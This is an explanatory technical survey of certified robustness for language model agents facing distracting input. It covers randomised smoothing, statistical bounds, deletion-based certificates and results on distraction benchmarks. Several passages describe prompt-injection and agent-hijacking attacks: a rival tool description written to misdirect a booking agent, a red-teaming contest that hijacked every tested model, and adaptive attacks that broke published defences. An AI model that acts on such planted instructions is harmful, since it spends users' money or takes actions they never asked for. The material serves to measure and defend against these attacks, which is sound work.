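# Certified robustness of language model agents against distracting input

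## Distractors, agents and what a guarantee can say

A language model agent is a system in which a language model reads inputs and chooses actions, such as which tool to call. Much of what it reads comes from neither its user nor its developer, including web pages, emails, search results and third-party tool descriptions. Some of this material is irrelevant to the task, and some may be intended to mislead. Certified robustness is the effort to prove, or to show with a stated level of statistical confidence, a bound on how often an agent still acts correctly when such material is present. This bound is called a certificate. Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers could prove that no sufficiently small change to the pixels would change the label. For text, there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change such as adding a paragraph. An agent's mistakes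 are also actions, which may be hard to undo.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting room for eight people on Thursday afternoon, for under £200. The model receives a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a call to a search tool. Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next call, and this repeats until a room is booked. By the time the model has to choose a booking tool, the text also contains a caterer's menu, the programme of last year's conference (with its own rooms and times) and a second booking tool. The second tool is described as the official one for all reservations, but it books a different venue at three times the price.

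The menu, the programme and the rival tool's description are all distractors, meaning content in the agent's input that does not help with the task. The menu and the programme are only irrelevant, because whoever wrote them was not thinking about the agent. The rival tool's description is adversarial because its author wrote it to change what agents do. An irrelevant distractor can still do damage, and it can even look like an instruction, such as a forgotten editing note in a document that reads "shorten this".

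Early work on agents that operate a screen studied distractions that nobody intended as attacks. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the contents of a screen into what serves the user's goal and what does not, and filled the second part with pop-up boxes, advertisements and fake search results. Across 1,198 such screens, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, followed the distraction in about 9% of cases and took a correct action in 74%. In most of the rest, it produced no valid action.

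Both sorts of distractor affect agents because of the same design feature. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the way current agents combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. The model has to work out from the words alone which parts are instructions and which are data. But the two sorts differ greatly in how they can be measured. Conference programmes appear in the input at a rate unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, so an evaluator can sample them and take an average. Someone writing a misleading tool description can study the agent, rewrite the description and try again, so an average over past descriptions may not predict the effect of the next one.

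### How much distraction costs

In the standard early demonstration, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size, to each of 100 school arithmetic word problems. They generated many variants of each problem and tested 4,000 in total. With a prompt that showed a worked solution, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every tested variant for only 6% of the problems.

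The models in that experiment are long obsolete, but the gap between 72.4% and 6% shows that a system with a tolerable average can still fail on nearly every problem when it faces the worst distractor. Both figures describe the same model on the same altered problems. The first is an average over distractors, and the second uses only the worst distractor for each problem. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the majority answer raised the average to 88.1% and the worst-case figure to 30%, a large gain that still left most problems with at least one distractor that led to a wrong answer.

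Newer models still have the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use, each in a clean version and three versions with distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the clean version, 70.8 with a random document added, and 48.0 with a "hard negative", a text generated to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These averages are harmonic means, so a few very low scores reduce them sharply. Giving a model tools and a multi-step workflow raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on distracting ones, apparently because early errors carried over into later steps.

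In Lee and colleagues' results, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0 to 60.5. A random document lowered it only to 90.0, and a random chat history to 84.0. These results conflict with the paper's claim that random text alone caused the drop to 60.5.

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where larger models cope worse with distractors than smaller ones. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model a task such as translation or extraction, plus a text containing three stray remarks that look like instructions, for example a formatting hint left over from another program or a colleague's note about tone. None of the remarks is hostile. An answer passes only if it does the task, ignores all three remarks and keeps the required format. In the Qwen3 family of open models, with step-by-step thinking switched off, the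 pass rate fell from 65.97% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion.

Su and colleagues suggest that larger models over-interpret. As evidence, they compared the probability each model assigned to good and distracted answers, using perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. For the smallest model, the perplexity of the distracted answers was 2.24 times that of the good ones. At 32 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.30. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the larger models in that family might assign its prose a higher probability for reasons unrelated to distraction.

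The trend also has exceptions. Thinking made the smaller Qwen3 models worse but helped the large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Leading proprietary models generally scored higher, though none was fully robust. So a larger model can be easier to distract, and a buyer who picks the most capable model won't necessarily get the most robust one.

### Measuring correctness under distraction

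All the measures below depend on a judge, the rule or model that decides whether an output counts as correct. For the room booking, the judge might be a few lines of code that compare the tool, room, date and price with the correct ones. DistractionIF used another language model as the judge, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

Clean accuracy is the share of tasks that the agent does correctly when nobody has added distractors. It is the figure most benchmarks report.

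Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. It is not the same as one minus accuracy. An attack can miss its goal and still ruin the task, for example if a booking assistant gives up and books nothing. An agent can also do what the attacker wanted and still complete the user's task. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests agents at the command line, traces many failures to agents that completed the user's task but also acted on a distractor, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

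Measured robustness also depends on whether success is counted per attempt or over repeated attempts. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through material the agents read. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attempts often take little effort. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts. CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts on another model and found that the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. A later post on the contest, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, adds that all 13 models were hijacked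 at least once and that more capable models were not consistently more robust.

Accuracy under tested attacks is the share of tasks on which the agent stays correct against everything the evaluator tried. Certified accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of test queries that the agent answers correctly with a proof that the answer stays correct under every allowed change to the input. The allowed changes form the perturbation set, which might contain every way of inserting up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) into the retrieved pages. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same definition for images, where the perturbation set is a ball of a given radius around the picture.

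For one fixed system, and one perturbation set that includes the unaltered input and all the tested attacks, these quantities fall in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under tested attacks ≤ clean accuracy

Nobody can observe the second term directly. Testing gives an upper bound on it, since each new attack can only reduce the number of answers that survive. Proof gives a lower bound. Most proof methods are conservative and may fail to certify an answer that is safe, so a low certified accuracy can reflect a weak agent or a weak proof. The 6% in the arithmetic experiment is a tested figure based on about forty sentences per problem, so the true figure over all irrelevant sentences cannot be higher.

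Testing falls far short of proof because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens, so an evaluator who tries a million of them has covered almost none. A sample supports a conclusion about untested cases when those cases come from the same source, but future attacks come from a different source than past ones because the attackers have seen the defence. As Cohen and colleagues put it for images, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

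CAISI's experiments show that an agent's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks fairly well, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for that model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

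An adaptive attacker adjusts its attack to the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the non-adaptive attacker reuses one fixed page without knowing the defence, while the adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page after each. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Testing a defence against known attacks is still useful because it can show that the defence fails, but a good result gives no lower bound on the defence's robustness to other attacks.

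### What a guarantee ranges over

Any guarantee worth the name contains a "for every" or a "for most", and the important thing is what comes after it.

A guarantee can cover every input in a perturbation set. If x is the original input, B(x) the perturbation set around it and g the agent, the guarantee is that g(x′) is the correct action for every x′ in B(x). For example, the assistant still calls the right booking tool whichever ten tokens someone inserts into the retrieved pages. This holds however clever the attacker is, and even if they know the defence, because the proof covers every ten-token insertion they could choose. But the guarantee is narrow. An eleventh token puts the input outside the set, and a rival tool description, at perhaps sixty tokens, is far outside it. The certified radius is the largest change the proof covers, and it is always worth checking whether a realistic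 distractor fits inside it.

A guarantee can also cover most draws from a declared distribution. The evaluator specifies a random process for choosing distractors, called the distractor distribution, such as "three pages at random from the company's intranet and one rival tool at random from this catalogue". The satisfaction probability is the chance that the agent meets a stated requirement when the distractors come from that process. For example, the evaluator might certify with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.95. The 95% confidence refers to how often this way of computing a bound gives a true one, not to how often the agent succeeds.

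Statistical certificates can handle whole pages and whole tools, which makes them attractive for agents, but they hold only for the declared process that generates the distractors. *No More, No Less* reports that the model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted distractors 88% of the time when they contained nothing specific to the task, 68% when they matched the surrounding files, and 50% when they were closely relevant to the task. A certificate computed on the first group would be sound for that group but would greatly overstate the robustness of an agent that encounters the third.

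A proof over every input in a set also covers any distribution that draws only from that set, but a guarantee about a distribution doesn't cover every input. With a satisfaction probability of 0.99, one distractor in a hundred may still make the agent fail, and an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

Finally, a guarantee can hold against every attack that meets an assumption. Guarantees in cryptography usually take this form. Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions of security there cover all attackers within some limit on computing power. For an agent, the assumption is more likely to concern what the attacker can access. Suppose an attacker can write anything in the pages the agent reads, but cannot change the user's request or the software that carries out tool calls. If that software refuses any payment above £200, no text can produce a larger payment through it, however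 the model reacts. This guarantee limits what the agent can do, but it does not ensure that the agent books the right room, and it fails if the attacker can edit the spending limit.

### Bounding a success rate from trials

To guarantee an agent's performance over a distribution of distractors, an evaluator runs n independent trials with freshly drawn distractors and counts the k trials in which the agent succeeds. The observed rate k/n is only an estimate of the true satisfaction probability p, so a certificate needs a margin for sampling error. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and uses the binomial distribution without approximation.

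The upper bound at confidence 1 − α is the value of p that solves

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. The left side is the probability of seeing k successes or fewer if the true rate is p. As p rises, so low a count becomes less and less likely, and the bound is the point at which its probability has dropped to α. The lower bound mirrors this. It is the p at which the probability of seeing k successes *or more* equals α:

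Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = α

If an agent succeeds in 180 of 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound (α = 0.05) on its true success rate is about 0.20, because at that rate a count of 180 or fewer would occur only about 5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.19 it would occur about 22% of the time, so 0.19 can't be ruled out. With 18 successes in 100 trials, the observed rate is the same but the bound rises to about 0.26. An upper bound on success certifies weakness, since the evaluator can be confident that the agent does no better than the bound under the declared distractors. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) reports bounds of this type, from 1,000 trials each, for agents that choose among tools.

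Someone who wants to deploy an agent needs the lower bound, which is simplest to calculate when no trial fails. Then k = n, the sum has a single term, and the equation becomes p^n = α, so the lower bound is α^(1/n). With 59 trials and no failures, it is 0.05^(1/59), or just over 0.95. Supporting 0.99 takes 299 trials without a failure, and 0.999 takes about 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate, so reducing that rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds fewer trials, since going from 95% to 99.9% confidence in the 0.95 bound raises the requirement only from 59 to 135. If the evaluator planned to allow one failure, 93 trials with one failure still support 0.95.

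The normal approximation is unreliable when the success rate is close to 100%. After 59 successes in 59 trials, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which implies certainty from a small sample. The Clopper–Pearson method is conservative, which suits a certificate. The actual coverage of its 95% bound is always at least 95% and often somewhat higher.

These bounds account only for random sampling error. The trials have to be independent, and a thousand runs built from five distractor templates may carry little more information than five runs. The agent also has to stay the same, so a bound computed before the provider updates the model does not apply to the new version. Finally, the evaluator has to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the stated confidence level.

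The same bound also appears in guarantees that cover every input in a perturbation set. For these, the evaluator runs the model on many randomly altered copies of one input rather than varying the distractors. Cohen and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability that a random copy yields the leading answer, and use it to derive a radius within which no change to the input can alter the majority vote.

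## How randomised smoothing produces a guarantee

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the outputs. The original model is called the base model, and the voting system built from it is called the smoothed model. The method needs only the base model's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for exact verification and on models available only through an API.

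For a single input, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the input and alter each one at random, for example by adding noise to an image or removing most of the words from a text.
2. Run the base model on every copy.
3. Take the most common answer.
4. Compute a lower bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, on the probability that a random copy yields that answer.
5. Convert this bound into a certified radius.

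Cohen and colleagues named the method in 2019 and proved the exact radius for one kind of noise. Two earlier papers had derived weaker guarantees from the same construction. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer, then a fresh 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its share of the vote. They used separate samples because an answer chosen for doing well in one sample tends to have an inflated share of the vote in that sample. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. They set the confidence level at 99.9% for each input.

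### Why nearby inputs get similar votes

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph slightly, and randomised smoothing adds heavy random noise to many copies of both the original and the changed version. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, a noisy copy of one picture could almost as easily have come from the other. The base model receives only the noisy copy, so its answer cannot depend on which picture the copy came from. The two pictures produce largely overlapping sets of copies, so the share of votes for any answer cannot differ much between them. A single run of the base model lacks this protection, because one small change can flip its answer.

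The proof obtains a numerical bound by assuming the worst about the base model. The evaluator knows only p, the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a randomised copy of the original input. Many possible models have the same p, and the certificate must hold for all of them, including the one most vulnerable to attack.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for this worst model as a packing problem. Each possible altered copy has one probability of arising from the original input and another of arising from the attacked input. The worst model gives the winning answer on the copies with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second, until their first probabilities add up to p, and gives a different answer on all other copies. This makes the winning answer's vote share on the attacked input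 as low as possible. If that share is still above one half, the attack cannot change the outcome of the vote for any model with that p.

The certified radius never shrinks as p rises, so it is safe to use a lower bound in place of the true p. It is also the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the base model's vote share alone.

### The Gaussian radius

For images, Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They measure the size of the attacker's change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When there are two possible answers, the certified radius is

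R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The worst base model for this kind of noise divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and gives the winning answer on one side only. A change of size s lowers that answer's vote share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). The share stays above one half as long as s < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

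Suppose p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could lower the vote share to about 0.75 at worst, and a change of size 0.64 could lower it to one half. The formula still holds with more than two possible answers, because it counts all the other answers together as one alternative. An evaluator who also has an upper bound on the runner-up's share can use that bound to get a larger radius.

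More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, so p tends to fall. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct at radius 0.5, using a smoothed model with 67% clean accuracy. At radius 3, the best noise level was four times as high, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%. Even a radius of 1 is small, since it would allow an attacker to change ten pixels by about 80 levels each on a scale of 255. The base model also has to learn to cope with noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

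The number of copies also limits the radius, because the lower bound on p stays below 1 even if every copy yields the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous copies give a radius of about 1.5σ, 1,000 give about 2.5σ and 100,000 give about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

More recent work often uses fewer copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, take about 2,000 model runs per input as typical and propose a substitute that cuts the certification step to one run. The substitute gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how often the system approves an answer flipped by an attack, averaged over future inputs, but guarantees nothing about any particular input.

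### Removing words instead of adding noise

Text has no natural equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), an early method for text, made altered copies of the input by swapping words for synonyms, and certified that no synonym substitution could change the answer. That guarantee requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. It also offers little protection against a distractor, which usually adds new content.

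Another approach limits how many parts of the input an attacker can change, but lets the attacker change them to anything. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives guarantees of this type using random replacement values. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead removes most of the input, which makes the proof short and gives larger certificates. On ImageNet, its median certificate covered changes to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for random replacement.

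The proof carries over directly to text. Each copy of a text with d tokens keeps k of them, chosen at random, and replaces each of the others with a blank. An attacker may rewrite any r tokens in any way but may not change the text's length. Insertions need a separate analysis because they shift the other tokens.

Use the same random choice of k positions for the original text and the attacked text. If none of the r rewritten positions is among them, the two copies are identical and the base model treats them identically. The votes can differ only when the choice includes at least one rewritten position. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k positions from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all the rewritten ones. The probability of including at least one is therefore

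Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

and no answer's vote share can rise or fall by more than Δ. If the winning answer has a share of p on the original text, it has at least p − Δ on the attacked text. The certificate holds when p − Δ > 0.5.

Take an email of 100 tokens, of which each copy keeps five, and an attacker who may rewrite five. The chance that a copy avoids all the rewritten tokens is

(95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.77

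so Δ is about 0.23, and the majority answer needs more than 0.73 of the votes. The formula makes no reference to what the attacker writes or to how the model works. It counts only how often the model sees any of the attacker's words.

Suppose a system has to decide whether an email is a booking request, and it answers "yes" for 780 of 1,000 randomised copies. The observed share is 0.78, but the certificate uses the 95% lower bound, which is about 0.76. Certifying six rewritten tokens would require a lower bound above 0.77, so the certified radius is five tokens.

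Requiring a clear majority can be too strict when there are several possible answers. If an agent chooses among three tools with vote shares of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and Δ is again 0.23, the leading tool could fall to 0.47 and fail the test above. But neither rival could rise above 0.38, so the leading tool would still win. In general, the lead has to exceed 2Δ. With 1,000 copies, that is a margin of about 460 votes before allowing for sampling error, and here the margin is 550. Levine and Feizi point out that this version needs valid bounds on all the vote shares at once, which loses some precision when there are many possible answers.

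A small k makes the certificate strong because the attacker's words rarely appear in a copy. If each copy of the same email kept 20 tokens, Δ for five rewritten tokens would be 0.68, and even a unanimous vote could not support a certificate. A small k also leaves the base model only a few scattered words to answer from. With five tokens, a model might still tell that an email concerns a booking, but it is unlikely to find the date, the number of people and the budget.

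Some systems remove each token independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate. The probability that all r rewritten tokens are deleted is then (deletion rate)^r, and Chen and colleagues derive the matching limit, Δ = 1 − (deletion rate)^r. With a deletion rate of 95% and five rewritten tokens, Δ is again about 0.23. The argument also applies to units other than tokens. *SMSR* (2026) applies it to an agent's stored memories, where the attacker controls a limited number of the entries that the agent might retrieve.

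### What the text certificates achieved

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, tested word removal on two classification tasks. They started with RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on texts with words removed. They used 5,000 copies of each text for certification.

| Task | Share of words removed | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
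|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| News topic | 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |
| News topic | 95% | 85.8% | 5 words |
| Film review sentiment | 30% | 92.4% | 1 word |
| Film review sentiment | 80% | 81.4% | 2 words |
| Film review sentiment | 90% | 49.6% | none |

The two tasks differ in how widely the evidence is spread. Many words in a news story point to its topic, so a model can lose most of them and still do well. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, and at a removal rate of 90% that word is usually missing. Much of an agent's work is closer to the review task, because a price limit or a date often appears only once.

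The certified radii in the table are probably somewhat too large. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β before subtracting it from the vote share, where β is the probability that the base model gives the winning answer on a copy that includes at least one of the changed positions. This is valid if β is measured at the positions the attacker chooses. But they estimate β over random positions, find that it is close to p, and use p instead. An attacker would choose the words that matter most, for which β can be higher.

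This can produce a false certificate. Suppose each copy of a review keeps 30% of the words, and the base model answers "positive" whenever the word "love" is visible and on 65% of the copies where it isn't. The share for "positive" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.76. For one changed word Δ is 0.3, so the shortcut gives a worst-case share of 0.76 − 0.76 × 0.3, or about 0.53, and certifies the answer. If the attacker replaces "love" with a word that always makes the model answer "negative", the true share falls to 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46, and the answer flips. Subtracting the whole of Δ gives 0.46, which is too low to certify the answer.

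The difference can matter at the settings in the table. For a 40-word text with four words kept and five changed, the safe rule requires a vote share of about 0.93, while the shortcut requires only 0.87.

### Inputs that mix text and images

Many agents read screenshots as well as text, and certifying each separately does not guarantee robustness when an attacker alters both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an attacker can change the answer while staying within the certified radius for the image and the one for the text. Both changes reduce the same lead in the vote, but each certificate assumes that the whole lead is available for its own input.

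Their solution is a single certificate that covers a stated number of token changes together with a stated amount of image change. They tested it on memes in which the picture and the caption were each harmless alone but harmful together. Separate certificates would cover decisions about the picture and the caption, not the decision about the whole meme. The worst base model is also calculated differently for images and text. With Gaussian noise, the relative likelihood of a copy under the original and changed inputs varies continuously, so one threshold determines which copies the worst model gets right. With text, large groups of copies have the same relative likelihood, and the worst model may have to get only part of a group right. Word removal is an easy case because there are only two groups, the copies that include a changed word and the copies that don't.

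### From generated text to a decision

Everything so far assumes a short list of possible answers, but an agent writes free text. Two copies of the same input will seldom produce exactly the same wording. If every distinct string counted as a separate answer, no answer would come near a majority.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by sorting the outputs into classes before counting them. Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and write a text in reply. Seferis and colleagues describe three ways to sort the replies:

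- A judge, usually another language model, labels each reply as harmful or harmless.
- The model controls a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as opening the gripper or turning left slowly, and each command is a class.
- A judge compares each new reply with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any that means the same. A reply with a new meaning starts a new class.

For a tool-using agent, the second method fits best, since the name of the chosen tool is already a class. The designer still has to decide how much of the action to include in the class. If the class is only "calls the right booking tool", the certificate still holds if the agent books the wrong Thursday. If the class includes the room, date and price, the votes may split among several slightly different calls.

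The result is simplest to interpret if we treat the model and the judge as one function, as Chen and colleagues do. The certificate then covers the judge's verdict, without assuming that the judge is accurate. It guarantees only that the verdict would stay "harmless", which is less useful if the judge is often wrong.

Seferis and colleagues derive a correction for the judge's errors. Let p be the true probability that a reply to a random copy belongs to the winning class, q the probability that the judge puts it there, and ε the judge's error rate. The judge counts a reply towards the winning class either because it belongs there and the judge is right, or because it doesn't and the judge is wrong:

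q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The evaluator substitutes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for q to get a valid lower bound on p. If the bound on q is 0.90 and the judge errs 5% of the time, the bound on p is about 0.94. The corrected bound is higher because random errors pull every vote towards an even split, which makes the measured majority smaller than the true one.

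The formula requires two classes and a judge that mistakes each for the other at the same rate, which must be below one half. Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more classes straightforward, but they prove only the two-class case.

The formula also needs the judge's actual error rate, although the paper describes ε as a bound on it. When q is above one half, a larger ε gives a larger p, so an evaluator who knows only that the judge errs at most 5% of the time, and enters 5%, may overstate the guarantee. The paper proves that q itself is a safe lower bound on p in this situation, provided that q is above one half and the other conditions hold.

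Equal error rates are the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a judge labels every harmless reply correctly but labels 20% of harmful replies as harmless. If 40% of replies are harmless, the judge will count 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%, as harmless. With enough copies, the system would certify that most replies are harmless when most are harmful.

Seferis and colleagues added noise to images that accompanied harmful requests. LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, wrote the replies and Gemma 2 judged them. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about half that with 10,000 copies, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four data-centre graphics cards, processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and processing 1,000 took about 38. One request failed to certify because the model mostly complied with it before any attack.

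These certificates cover only changes to the image, with the text prompt held fixed. For text, Chen and colleagues also allow for a judge in their theory, but they warn that certifying a language model's full output may still be difficult in practice. In their experiments, they certify a simpler system, a detector that labels requests as harmful or harmless. With GPT-4o as the base model, the average certified radius on a standard set of harmful requests was 2.02 tokens.

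### The guarantee belongs to the vote

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model. If a developer certifies a voting system but then deploys the base model on the full, unaltered text, users have no guarantee. The deployed system has to make the random copies and take the vote for every input.

The system can choose an answer by majority vote with far fewer noisy copies of the input than certification needs, but a small vote may be too close to decide the answer reliably. Cohen and colleagues let their system abstain when this happens. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can use a change just inside the certified radius to push the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains even though the true majority hasn't changed. Abstaining may be as bad as a wrong answer for an assistant that has to book a room by noon.

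A deployed system also has access only to the text it receives, which someone may already have altered. The guarantee still holds for substitutions, because undoing them takes as many substitutions as the attacker made. If the received text has a certified radius of five tokens and the attacker substituted no more than five, the original text lies within that radius, so the system would have given it the same answer.

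That answer may still be wrong. A smoothed model that picks the overpriced booking tool on 95% of the copies of its input will have a large certified radius around its mistake. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but measuring it requires a test set with known answers, and only the certificate is available when a system is in use. In an ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that ordinary randomised smoothing certified about 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong answer.

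## Why token-level guarantees weaken as distracting text grows

A distractor usually adds text to an agent's input without changing the task. For example, a request to book a room stays the same when a caterer's menu appears beside it. A smoothing certificate can treat this as the insertion of r tokens anywhere in the input, with the original tokens left unchanged. The guarantee for insertion weakens exponentially as r grows.

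### The insertion certificate

Suppose smoothing deletes each token independently with probability p, and the correct answer gets a share μ of the votes on the clean input. After someone inserts r tokens, a randomised copy loses all of them with probability p^r. Such a copy looks just like a randomised copy of the clean input, so the model answers correctly on a share μ of these copies. Whatever it does on the others, the correct answer keeps at least

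p^r · μ

of the votes. It therefore keeps its majority as long as p^r · μ > 1/2, or

r < log(2μ) / log(1/p)

In practice the evaluator uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for μ. The formula holds regardless of what the inserted text contains or where it goes.

Insertion is slightly easier to certify than rewriting, because rewriting also destroys part of the task. With μ = 0.8 and a deletion rate of 95%, the certificate covers nine inserted tokens but only six rewritten ones.

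The table shows how many inserted tokens the certificate would cover if μ stayed at 0.99, and how the same deletion rate affects a 40-token question.

| Deletion rate | Inserted tokens covered at μ = 0.99 | Average question tokens left | Chance that the whole question disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 67 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.5% | 136 | 0.2 | 82% |

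The second column is unrealistic for the higher rates. At 99%, the question disappears entirely about two times in three, and the model then gives the same answer whatever the question was. If that answer is wrong, μ cannot exceed about one third, which is too low for any certificate, even if the model could answer perfectly from a single surviving word.

The guarantee weakens because smoothing deletes the task and the distractor at the same rate. For the certificate to hold, the smoothed copies of the input must contain fewer than about 0.7 distractor tokens on average. If the distracting text is as long as the task, the copies also contain fewer than about 0.7 task tokens on average.

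This limits what any deletion rate can achieve. An ideal model would answer correctly whenever at least one of the question's n tokens survives, and give a fixed wrong answer otherwise. Its μ would be 1 − p^n, so the certificate would require p^r · (1 − p^n) > 1/2. Even with the best choice of p, this fails once r exceeds about 29% of n. For a 40-token question, the limit is 11 inserted tokens, at a deletion rate of about 96%. Real models need more than one word to work out what someone is asking, so their limit is lower.

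Ordinary distractors are much longer. A 100-word English paragraph is about 130 tokens, and covering it would take a deletion rate of roughly 99.5%. Shi and colleagues added single irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, and even these, at perhaps 15 tokens each, would need a rate of about 96%. At that rate, a 40-token problem would keep fewer than two tokens on average.

### Where heavy deletion works

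The insertion bound comes from research on malware. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, deleted random bytes from Windows programs and let a neural network vote on whether each program was malicious. Their certificate covers edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If an attacker inserts a units, substitutes s and removes d, the correct answer keeps at least

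p^(a − d) · (μ − 1 + p^(s + d))

of the votes. With insertions alone, this is p^a · μ. Smoothing needs only random deletions to cover all three kinds of edit, because deletion can reduce the original sequence and the edited one to the same shorter sequence.

On one collection of programs, a deletion rate of 99.5% gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes. Clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the network without smoothing. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the median radius rose to 688 bytes and clean accuracy fell to 83.7%. A unanimous vote would give 138 and 692 bytes at these rates, so the network was already close to the formula's maximum.

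The network could tolerate such heavy deletion because programs are long and contain many signs of what they do. The median radius was only about 0.06% of the file size, which suggests the files were around 250 kilobytes. Keeping one byte in 200 would still leave more than a thousand bytes of such a file. A 40-token question has far less redundancy.

*CERT-ED* (2024) applied the same deletion method to the tokens of ordinary text and allowed more than two possible answers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) made the deletion rate rise with the length of the input. Once the rate is above its minimum, each copy keeps about the same number of tokens on average, however long the text is. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts text also changes the deletion rate, and the proof must then compare copies made at two different rates.

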